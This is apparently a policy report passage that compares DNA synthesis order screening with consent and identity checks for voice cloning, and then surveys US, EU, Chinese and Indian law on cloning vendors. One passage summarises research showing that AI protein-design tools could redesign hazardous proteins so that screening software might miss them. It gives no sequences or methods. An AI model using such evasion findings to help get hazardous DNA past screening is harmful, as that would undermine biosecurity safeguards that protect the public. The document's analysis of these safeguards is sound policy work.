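Screening was voluntary under American policy from 2010, when the health department first issued guidance, until the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework required laboratories that received federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen stretches of 50 nucleotides, cover more kinds of hazard and look for separate orders that could be combined into something dangerous.

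On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens.

The replacement came 15 months late. The White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its main provisions:

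- Laboratories with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers.
- Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the government's standards institute, NIST, has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and retain their records for eight years or more.
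- NIST will test both the software and the suppliers by playing the part of an attacker.
- A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The biggest change under the new policy is that NIST verifies the screening software and the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Those statements were comparable to the ticked box in voice cloning.

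Scientists who commented to the journal *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations, Wang Fang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some key terms vague and wanted suppliers to screen all their customers.

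Nothing yet requires all DNA synthesis suppliers to screen orders. The policy mentions applying screening to all orders but contains no means of enforcing it, and a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them. Neither had passed by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

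Support for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening is unusually broad. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American synthetic DNA companies in signing an open letter calling for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, because those that already screen compete with firms that save money by not screening.

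### Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Britain published guidance on screening both sequences and customers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, goes further than the American policy. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that it would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever its customers are. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

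New Zealand has a similar bill, which has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rules, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders.

American rules also affect some foreign suppliers. Buyers in the United States account for about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign companies must meet American conditions to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think that a law covering the whole US market could reduce risk in roughly half of global orders. They infer this from suppliers' incentives rather than from measurements, and a supplier could screen only its American orders.

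### How well order screening works

The most quoted figure on coverage comes from the industry and dates from 2009, when the IGSC's five founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium gave the same figure in 2018. Capacity is a poor measure of protection, because a malicious customer can look for a supplier in the other 20%. It is also of little use for judging companies that sell only short pieces of DNA.

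Membership in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is limited evidence of good screening. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the American research consortium EBRC, companies had to demonstrate that they could screen to join the IGSC, which then had 23 members, but they did not have to repeat the test. Monrad and colleagues' targets for 2030, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), suggest that the field still has far to go. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

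Researchers have examined the screening software more closely than they have examined the suppliers. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening software might no longer recognise them. The software looks for similarity to known sequences, and the redesigned versions were much less similar. Developers updated the software, which reduced the weakness. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software.

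In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four updated tools the harder task of recognising proteins of concern from fragments of their sequences. The test used 5,505 sequences for proteins of concern, nearly all redesigned by AI, and 1,036 for harmless proteins. Two tools did about as well on fragments of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. A third missed too many hazardous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both did better.

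They scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error. If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences that a tool classifies correctly, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on fragments of 50 nucleotides. With these numbers of sequences, a tool that caught 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would score 0.80, and one that caught 80% and wrongly flagged 15% would score 0.52. Other mixtures of errors can give the same scores.

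These results are encouraging but somewhat overstate the tools' performance. The researchers included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught as whole sequences, so the scores do not measure how many a tool would miss altogether. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use such software. The researchers expect the current approach to become less effective as protein design improves, and say that no tool that can predict what a sequence does is ready for use.

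A good score in a software test also doesn't show that the supplier's staff would follow up a flag properly. Test orders can show whether they would, and under the new policy NIST will have to run them.

### The two fields side by side

The comparison with voice cloning is an inference from the rules and tests in each field, not a finding of the DNA researchers.

| | DNA order | Voice clone |
| --- | --- | --- |
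| What the request reveals | Whether the sequence resembles a known hazard | Perhaps whose voice it is, but not whether they agreed |
| Shared list of hazards | Yes, though tools rank the risks differently | No; some vendors block a set of well-known voices |
| Who can become a supplier | A company with a chemistry operation | Anyone with a server and an open-weight model |
| What the customer receives | A molecule, sent to an address | A sound file |
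| Usual wait | About a day for short pieces, a week for genes | Seconds |
| Worst harm | A pandemic | Multimillion-dollar fraud, a ruined career, deceived voters |
| Route around suppliers | Benchtop synthesisers | Open-weight models |

The first row matters most. A gene from the smallpox virus is hazardous whoever orders it, but the risk from a voice recording depends on who uploads it. The same recording of a woman reading a bedtime story is harmless if she uploaded it herself and may be the start of a fraud if a stranger did.

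DNA suppliers can't read customers' intentions either. Vaccine developers need genes from dangerous viruses, so the decision on a flagged order still depends on who the customer is. But suppliers can use the sequence to decide which customers to investigate. If a supplier receives 100,000 orders, flags 1% of them and spends 15 minutes on each flagged order, the review takes 250 hours. A voice vendor can't narrow down 100,000 clone requests this way, because the speaker in any of them might not have consented to being cloned, so it faces the 25,000 hours of review calculated earlier.

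A shared list of voices would not give cloning services an equivalent to the list of dangerous sequences used to screen DNA orders. The DNA list is the same for every customer, but speakers consent to particular customers. A narrator may license her voice to one publisher and refuse another. A registry would have to record each permission, keep it up to date and identify speakers from recordings. Voice matching is also far less exact than DNA matching. Two 50-letter DNA sequences almost never match by chance, but even a false match rate of one in 1,000 would make a long list of voices unworkable.

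Shipping a physical product helps DNA suppliers screen customers. A customer has to give a delivery address, which the supplier can look up on a map and compare with the institution's, and delivery to a private home is a reason to ask questions. A voice cloning customer needs only an internet connection and may have copied the audio file several times before anyone looks at the account.

A delay that scientists would accept might drive voice customers away. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) gives typical delivery times of 24 hours for short pieces of DNA and about a week for genes, so two extra days for a flagged gene would be irritating but tolerable. Voice customers would not wait two days for each line of dialogue. A vendor could, however, impose the delay only when a customer creates a clone, which happens once, and keep later speech generation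 instant. An audiobook publisher with a three-month schedule would hardly notice, but a patient cloning their voice before surgery the next morning would need a faster route.

The difference in harm affects how many misses each industry can accept. Suppose scammers attempt 1,000 family-emergency calls that would each bring in $5,400. A control that stops 90% of them saves $4.86 million, and the 100 that succeed do not undo that benefit. With DNA, a single missed order could in the worst case contribute to a pandemic that does more damage than all the other orders would have. This justifies burdening honest scientists more than honest voice customers, and it makes a partly effective control more useful in voice cloning than in DNA synthesis.

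Voice vendors should find it easier than DNA suppliers to learn whether their controls work. Voice fraud happens often enough for a vendor to compare the months before and after it introduces a check. Deliberate attacks with DNA are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of whether screening works, so DNA suppliers depend on artificial tests. However, DNA suppliers have put their screening software through published comparisons, while voice vendors have published almost no figures on how their own controls perform.

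### Benchtop synthesisers and open-weight models

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Like an open-weight speech model, it lets the user work without sending each request to a supplier. But its manufacturer can build screening into the machine, and the new American policy requires this. A synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, and it may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has checked. SecureDNA's developers designed their system to work on such machines.

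According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the lock policy applies only to new machines, not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer replacements but does not require them to.

Still, this gap should shrink over time. Old machines break down, and a synthesiser needs a steady supply of chemicals. British guidance already extends screening to sales of reagents made for particular machines, which gives suppliers some influence after the original sale. An open-weight model, however, does not wear out or need supplies, and users can remove any built-in check from their own copies.

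The two routes also differ in how much work remains. Epstein and colleagues note that obtaining short pieces of DNA is only the first step in the complicated process of making a working pathogen. Someone who gets round a DNA supplier still needs a laboratory and considerable skill, while someone who generates a convincing voice clip at home needs only a telephone number and a cover story.

Gronvall calls DNA order screening one tool among many and points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her argument resembles the case for telephone authentication and bank checks against voice fraud, but in both cases, having a second line of defence doesn't justify neglecting a cheap first one.

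### What voice vendors could adopt

The IGSC began with five competitors that agreed on a protocol, partly so that a customer refused by one could not buy from another. A handful of large voice vendors could likewise agree on a common minimum without using identical technology. Carter and colleagues recommend that DNA standards specify what a supplier must verify and let the evidence vary with local circumstances. For voice cloning, the minimum might be evidence from the speaker beyond the customer's own statement, whether a fresh spoken phrase, a signed release or confirmation from a hospital.

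The 2009 dispute suggests that it is risky to let vendors write such a standard alone. Two of the largest DNA synthesis suppliers first proposed the cheaper method and dropped it only after others in the field objected. Voice cloning vendors left to themselves might do no more than improve the wording of a tick box.

DNA suppliers reserve their most expensive checks for orders that contain a hazardous sequence. Voice cloning vendors also have tiers of checks, but often base them on the type of clone, which is a poor guide to the risk of fraud. Tiers based on risk would instead depend on signs such as a new account, an uploaded recording of somebody else or a script about bail money. These signs are much less informative than a match with a smallpox gene, so a larger share of the customers investigated would be honest than in DNA screening.

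Some voice cloning customers could prove their legitimacy through an institution. An approved film studio or speech clinic could vouch for its own users, much as a biosafety officer signs for a researcher ordering synthetic DNA. Freelancers and patients without such an institution would need another route, as independent researchers do.

Keeping order records for eight years is reasonable for DNA synthesis, because an investigator might have to trace a pathogen long after the order. Keeping every sentence that a patient speaks through a cloned voice for that long would be excessive. Voice cloning vendors could keep proof of consent for as long as the clone exists, and delete scripts and audio fingerprints after a period based on how long victims usually take to report fraud. A year might be enough, but vendors would need data on reporting delays to know.

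Anyone with $5 and a willing colleague can make a test purchase from a voice vendor, as Consumer Reports did, without the safety problems of ordering hazardous DNA. An independent body could test every large vendor this way a few times a year, under ordinary customer names. It should not test vendors only once, on entry, as the IGSC did with its members early on, because cloning systems improve too quickly.

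DNA specialists seem to disagree about publishing the results. Monrad and colleagues want policies that leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The American government will publish a list of approved suppliers, which helps buyers comply but also shows which suppliers are not on it. For voice cloning, publication is clearly the better choice. A scammer can find a lax vendor in an afternoon by trying a few, so secrecy protects the public very little, and publishing a bad result gives the vendor a reason to improve.

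Wittmann and colleagues did not publish their test sequences because the sequences could help someone evade screening. Researchers can apply for access through IBBIS. Someone who discovers that a new cloning system passes most consent checks could likewise share samples privately with vendors and detection companies, then publish the overall results once those companies have had time to respond.

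In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious DNA orders and look for related ones at other suppliers. Under the new American policy, screening services report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could then notice one person approaching several companies.

Voice vendors have a similar need because a banned scammer can open an account elsewhere within minutes. But a list of everyone who failed a check would mostly contain honest people, as the earlier example of consent checks showed. Vendors should share only cases that a reviewer has confirmed as abuse, remove them after a fixed time, and let the customer appeal. Scrambled card numbers or device identifiers could replace names, though card numbers would not help identify a scammer who uses each stolen card only once.

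The American DNA policy works through purchasing. Most research on human pathogens depends on federal money, so a supplier that ignores the rules loses many of its customers. Publishers, studios and hospitals could likewise agree to buy voice cloning only from vendors that pass independent tests. That would influence vendors that want their business, but it would have little effect on one that relies on $5 subscriptions from strangers, just as the federal policy has little effect on a DNA supplier with only private customers.

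## What the law requires of voice cloning vendors

American law punishes people who deceive others with a voice clone, but no federal statute requires a vendor to confirm the speaker's consent, identify its customers or watermark its audio. Regulators can try to derive such duties from general consumer protection law. China, the European Union and India impose some of these duties on vendors, though none of the three requires a vendor to confirm consent with the speaker.

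### Penalties for the person who deceives

Since April 2024 an FTC rule has banned impersonating a business or a government body. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to create and distribute a "forged digital likeness", such as a synthetic recording that closely resembles a real person, without that person's consent. In Washington State, it is a crime to knowingly distribute one for an unlawful purpose, such as fraud or harassment. Laws like these help once the police have a suspect, but in voice cloning cases the police often don't have one.

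The Consumer Federation of America wants officials in both states to use these laws against Speechify too. Its best example is the "Barack Obama voice simulator", because Speechify made and sold that voice. The argument is weaker for clones that customers make. A vendor that generates speech from any script without reviewing it doesn't share the scammer's purpose, and Washington's law exempts interactive computer services. The Federation argues that Speechify should not get the exemption because its own software generates the speech.

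### When a missing safeguard is unfair

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show three things:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

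The second part is the easiest to prove for a service that relies on self-attestation, because someone whose voice a stranger clones from a video has no dealings with the vendor and no way to stop the cloning.

On the first part, a vendor's argument that the scammer caused the loss has failed before. Brookman and Gedye (2024), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, cite the FTC's case against Qchex, an online service for creating and sending cheques. Qchex did not properly check that its customers controlled the bank accounts they drew on, and fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Qchex had itself acted unfairly, although others had committed the fraud.

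The FTC's case against Qchex is probably the closest precedent for voice cloning, but the FTC had much better evidence in that case. Qchex had frozen more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, which proved both the harm and the company's knowledge of it. No voice cloning vendor has published a comparable figure.

The third part depends on which benefits one weighs. A regulator who weighed all the benefits of voice cloning against the fraud might well clear the vendor. The consumer groups weigh only the benefits of leaving out one particular check, which are the money the vendor saves and the minutes its customers save.

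The narrower comparison seems right, since the practice they object to is the missing check. But it makes displacement, the movement of blocked fraud to other tools, relevant to the legal argument. Suppose a vendor's clones lead to $2 million in losses a year, and a consent check would block half of that at a cost of $200,000, including customers' time. If half of the blocked fraud goes ahead with another tool, the check prevents $500,000 of losses and is worth its cost, but if nine-tenths does, it prevents only $100,000 and isn't. A vendor could therefore defend relying on a ticked consent box by arguing that offenders would switch to open-weight models, and a regulator would need evidence about what blocked offenders do next.

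### The claims against Speechify

The Consumer Federation makes unfairness claims about Speechify's lack of identity checks, its checkbox and its leaky paywalls. It argues that the company has known the checkbox is weak since at least 2025, when Consumer Reports published its study. Speechify's marketing told people they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling a loved one's voice. The company requires business customers who use its API to disclose that the speech is synthetic, but has no similar requirement for individual users. That suggests it understood the risk and chose not to apply the same rule to everyone.

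The complaint's main gap is that it names no victim. All the scam recordings it describes came from the testers, and its loss figures cover impostor scams in general.

The deception claims avoid part of this problem because they concern what Speechify led its customers to believe. The FTC must show that a statement or practice is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and that it is material, meaning it affects their choices. The Federation argues that a reasonable person would take Speechify's unchecked script for a real test of consent and trust the company more because of it.

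That is plausible, and easier to prove than fraud by unknown customers. But it is a poor way to establish a duty to screen, because Speechify could end the deception by removing the script or admitting that it checks nothing, without making a stranger's voice any safer. The complaint also alleges that Speechify hid a no-refund policy from subscribers, and a regulator could settle that claim alone without addressing voice cloning.

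Neither the FTC nor any state attorney general appears to have announced action against Speechify since the Federation filed the complaint in July 2026. The FTC doesn't have to answer such complaints and normally keeps its investigations confidential, so four months without an announcement is weak evidence that it isn't investigating. Senator Hassan also wrote to vendors in April, but only to request information.

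### Whether Section 230 protects a vendor

Speechify's most likely defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. The protection does not cover content the service helped create or develop, even in part.

The Federation argues that a voice vendor helps create the cloned speech. The customer supplies a short recording and a text, and the vendor's model produces new speech. The complaint relies on three decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a housing site lost its protection because it made users state discriminatory preferences. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the court allowed a claim that a site had failed to warn its users of a known danger. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), it allowed a claim about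 a feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. All three decisions concerned something the company had done or failed to do, apart from publishing.

Speechify could reply that it offers a neutral tool and that the customer chooses every word. This reply is stronger for a false tax demand read in a ready-made voice, where the lie is in the customer's text, than for a plea for bail money in a grandson's cloned voice, where much of the lie is in the voice that the vendor's software made. The complaint cites no decision that applies Section 230 to synthetic speech, so either side could win.

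The paper's argument about state law is less careful. It quotes the sentence in Section 230 that lets states enforce laws consistent with the section, but leaves out the next sentence, which bars state claims that are inconsistent with it. State officials would still have to win the argument about who created the speech.

### The Rytr decision and liability for supplying the means

A vendor might also be liable for giving a fraudster the means to deceive. The FTC's proposed impersonation rule included a clause on this liability. Several commenters said it did not explain when suppliers would be liable, and some wanted the FTC to require proof of knowledge. The FTC decided that the clause needed more analysis and left it out of the final rule, published on 1 March 2024.

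On the same day, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals too. The ban would also have applied to anyone who supplied goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that the buyer would use them for unlawful impersonation. These changes would have filled two gaps in the existing rule, which did not cover a scammer posing as someone's grandson or the vendor who supplied the scammer's tools.

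Brookman and Gedye supported the proposal but wanted it to state what a supplier with such knowledge must do. They suggested "reasonable measures", meaning any measure whose benefits to consumers exceed its drawbacks. Industry groups had asked for narrower rules. One wanted liability only for actual knowledge, which Brookman and Gedye thought would reward companies for not looking. Another wanted liability to require both knowledge and a failure to act. Brookman and Gedye replied that a company could then escape liability by adding a line to its terms of service.

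The FTC gave notice of an informal hearing in December 2024. Consumer Reports has since asked it to "recommence work", and the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule.

A year after that notice, the FTC took a much narrower view of suppliers' liability in a case about Rytr, an AI writing service. In 2024 the agency had accused Rytr of helping customers produce fake product reviews, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering its review generator. The FTC cancelled that settlement on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the cancellation the agency's first step in carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for a review of past FTC orders that burden AI innovation.

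The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the agency or the courts have held suppliers of the means liable. Voice vendors fit them unevenly:

- The supplier hands sellers deceptive marketing material. This rarely describes a voice vendor, whose customers write the scripts.
- The product is inherently deceptive. The FTC thinks this "plainly wrong" for anything with a legitimate use, which rules out a general cloning service.
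- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will break the law with it. A vendor that keeps serving an account after a bank has reported it for fraud might qualify. One that knows only that some of its customers must be scammers probably would not.

The third situation gives a vendor a reason not to screen scripts or review accounts, because doing so could turn up evidence that makes it liable. A "reason to know" standard reduces this problem only if courts expect vendors to make these checks.

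The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim against Rytr. The original complaint had not shown that anyone published the reviews or that readers lost money. The agency also found that it had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. The order quotes the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had warned in a dissent that the theory would condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers".

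One important difference between a voice clone and a pencil is that the vendor could ask the speaker's permission before making the clone. Evidence of harm from voice fraud is also much stronger than it was for Rytr's reviews. But a complaint based on testers' recordings has the same weakness that the FTC found in the Rytr case. The order leaves more room for the deception claims because it supports holding companies accountable for misleading consumers about what their AI can do.

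### Tennessee's law and the case against LOVO

Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024 and gives everyone, famous or not, a right in their own voice. It lets people sue anyone who publishes a voice knowing that its owner did not authorise the use. The Consumer Federation relies on this clause in its Tennessee appendix, and on the Obama voice in particular. Another clause covers tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service could argue that unauthorised cloning is not its primary purpose because most of its customers have permission.

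The clearest court test of a vendor is a case against LOVO over voices the company itself sold. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had recorded scripts for clients on the freelance site Fiverr, and the clients told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. The actors later found synthetic versions of their voices on sale under other names, and sued in 2024. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their claims under federal law but let them pursue part of their copyright claim, along with claims for breach of contract and under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws.

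The LOVO ruling makes it riskier for a vendor to build its own catalogue of voices without proper permission. It also confirmed that copyright in a recording does not stop someone from imitating the voice. It did not decide what LOVO owes to people whose voices its customers upload.

### What the NO FAKES Act would ask of toolmakers

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a national right in one's voice and appearance. It has sponsors from both parties, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*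 (2026). It does not appear to have passed since, and it will lapse in early January unless it becomes law.

The bill treats publishing a clone and supplying a cloning tool separately. Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised "digital replica" available to the public could face a lawsuit. A toolmaker could face one only if its product meets at least one of three conditions:

1. Its main design purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of one or more specifically identified people.
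2. It has little other commercial use.
3. The company markets it for that purpose, or knowingly lets a partner do so.

Other toolmakers have a safe harbour from liability for replicas that their customers publish. Who qualifies depends mainly on the words "specifically identified". An app that imitates one named singer without permission would fall outside the safe harbour, and so might a product sold as a Barack Obama simulator. A service that offers to clone anyone's voice would probably qualify because it is not tied to an identified person. So would a general open-weight model, but not one trained to imitate a named actor.

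To be liable, the toolmaker must also know what its product is or deliberately avoid knowing. A company that isn't an online service can avoid liability by withdrawing the product as soon as practicable after learning of the problem. If such a company loses in court, it owes each injured party the greater of $25,000 per product or that party's actual losses plus the company's related profits. A court can add punitive damages for wilful conduct.

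The bill would not require vendors to verify consent, identify customers or watermark audio. It would affect consent indirectly, because a licence from a living adult would have to be signed, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and last no more than ten years. A spoken consent phrase alone would probably not count as a licence.

The bill also fits published clones better than scam calls. It covers communication to the public, which may not include a call to a single person. A person whose voice appears in an online video could have a court clerk order the platform to identify the uploader, but this would not help identify a scam caller, because a phone call involves no upload.

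The bill would count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so vendors and platforms could not use Section 230 as a defence against claims under it. It would replace some state claims over replicas in expressive works, but would leave in place laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including those on cloning tools, so the ELVIS Act would remain in force.

### Duties on providers in China, the EU and India

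China imposes the broadest duties. Under its deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, providers must verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. They must also review what users enter and what the system produces. A provider that offers voice editing must prompt its customer to inform the speaker and obtain the speaker's separate consent, but it doesn't have to confirm that the customer did so.

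Further Chinese labelling rules, in effect since September 2025, require an audible notice in synthetic speech and a hidden label in the file's metadata. A provider can leave out the audible notice at a customer's request if it agrees on responsibilities with the customer and keeps a record of the customer's identity for at least six months. This exception is sensible for audiobooks.

The EU's AI Act mainly requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that machines can detect it. The mark must be as robust as is technically feasible, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December. The Act does not require identity checks or the speaker's consent, though EU data protection law requires a legal basis for processing a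 person's voice. Unusually, the marking duty also applies to systems under open-source licences, although users can delete the marking step.

India's internet rules, as amended in February 2026, require companies that let users create synthetic material to take reasonable technical measures against unlawful content, including deceptive imitations of a person's voice. These companies must also put a spoken disclosure at the start of synthetic audio and, where feasible, embed metadata with a unique identifier. A scammer can remove the spoken disclosure in seconds. Hearing it before every sentence would be intolerable for a patient who talks through a voice clone, so the rule's effect on such patients depends heavily on how officials apply it to live speech.

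| | Identify customers | Speaker's consent | Mark the audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Yes | Prompt the customer to obtain it | Audible notice and metadata |
| EU AI Act | No | No duty | Machine-readable mark |
| India | No general duty | No check, but measures against deceptive imitation | Spoken notice and metadata |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | No | Written licence, with no duty to verify | No |

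Of China, the EU and India, only China has a substantial public record of enforcement, since the EU's and India's duties are too new to have much of one. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, China's internet regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. These included tools that cloned voices or faces without permission, but the total does not separate them from other products or show how many products later became available again. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to pay a voice actor 250,000 yuan after one had given the other her recordings to build a synthetic voice. Neither the campaign total nor the ruling shows whether fraud fell.

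### Speech, privacy, small developers and foreign vendors

Satirists rarely get permission from the politicians they mock, so a strict consent rule would end most parody with cloned voices, though satirists could still hire impressionists. When the NO FAKES Act was in committee, senators from both parties raised concerns about free speech, and the industry group NetChoice said that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties. The bill exempts parody, news, commentary and documentaries. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that it also lets users contest a removal, which earlier drafts did not. But the user has to sign before a notary, and the platform must wait at least 14 days before restoring the clip, by which time a joke about a recent debate is out of date. A consent requirement for vendors would need its own exception, perhaps for parody that carries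 an audible label.

Identity checks leave vendors holding data that thieves want, and China's rules show that a government can use the same checks to end anonymous speech. Brookman and Gedye's reasonableness test partly addresses these risks because it would reject a measure whose harm to consumers exceeds the fraud it prevents. A law could also require evidence of the speaker's consent without requiring every customer's passport, and it could make vendors delete identity documents soon after checking them.

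Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If a compliant system costs $200,000 a year, that is two cents per customer for a service with ten million customers and $20 per customer for one with 10,000. Brookman and Gedye call safeguards a reasonable cost of doing business. They noted in 2024 that few companies offered voice cloning to the public, but open-weight models have since made it much easier to start such a company. If small vendors were exempt, scammers would use them. Cheap shared checks would be better, like the free screening software that DNA suppliers can use.

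The law is hardest to enforce against foreign vendors. The EU's marking duty applies to any provider that sells in the EU market, wherever it is based, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets there. Governments can put pressure on the payment companies and app stores that such vendors depend on. Pressure from payment companies worked on Civitai and would probably work on a vendor that charges $5 by credit card. It would not affect a free website or a model that someone runs on their own computer.

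### What an enforcement record would have to show

A duty changes a vendor's behaviour if ignoring it costs more than complying. If *p* is the yearly chance of a penalty and *F* its size, a vendor that cares only about money will comply when

*p* × *F* > *C*

where *C* is the yearly cost of compliance. With *C* at $200,000, the EU's maximum of €15 million would be enough at a yearly chance of about 1.5%, treating a euro as roughly a dollar. Under the NO FAKES Act's minimum award, eight people would have to sue successfully every year. Few victims could do that, because they would first have to find out which service made the clone.

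Test purchases would show whether a legal duty had changed vendors' behavior, which counts of fines or banned products would not. An independent body could try to clone volunteers' voices without their consent, testing the same vendors from countries with and without the duty, before and after it takes effect. The estimated effect is the change in the share of attempts refused where the duty applies, minus the change elsewhere. If refusals rose from 20% to 70% in countries with the duty and from 20% to 40% in the others, the duty would account for about 30 percentage points. This method would underestimate the effect if a vendor adopted the stricter check worldwide.

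The testers should return a year later, since a company under investigation may behave well only while officials are watching. They should also test small and foreign vendors, and count services that closed or moved abroad. If the large vendors became stricter while new services without checks took their customers, the duty would have changed vendors' conduct without preventing much fraud.
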